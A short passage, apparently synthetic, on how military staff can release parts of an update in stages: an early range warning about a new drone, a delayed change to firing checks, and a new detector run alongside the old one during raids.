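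The staff can also release parts of an update at different times. A provisional warning that the new drone may fly 450 km can go out the same day, because it only makes planners more careful. A change that would let crews fire without a second check should wait for the full test. As part of that test, the new detector can run beside the old one during real raids without controlling anything.
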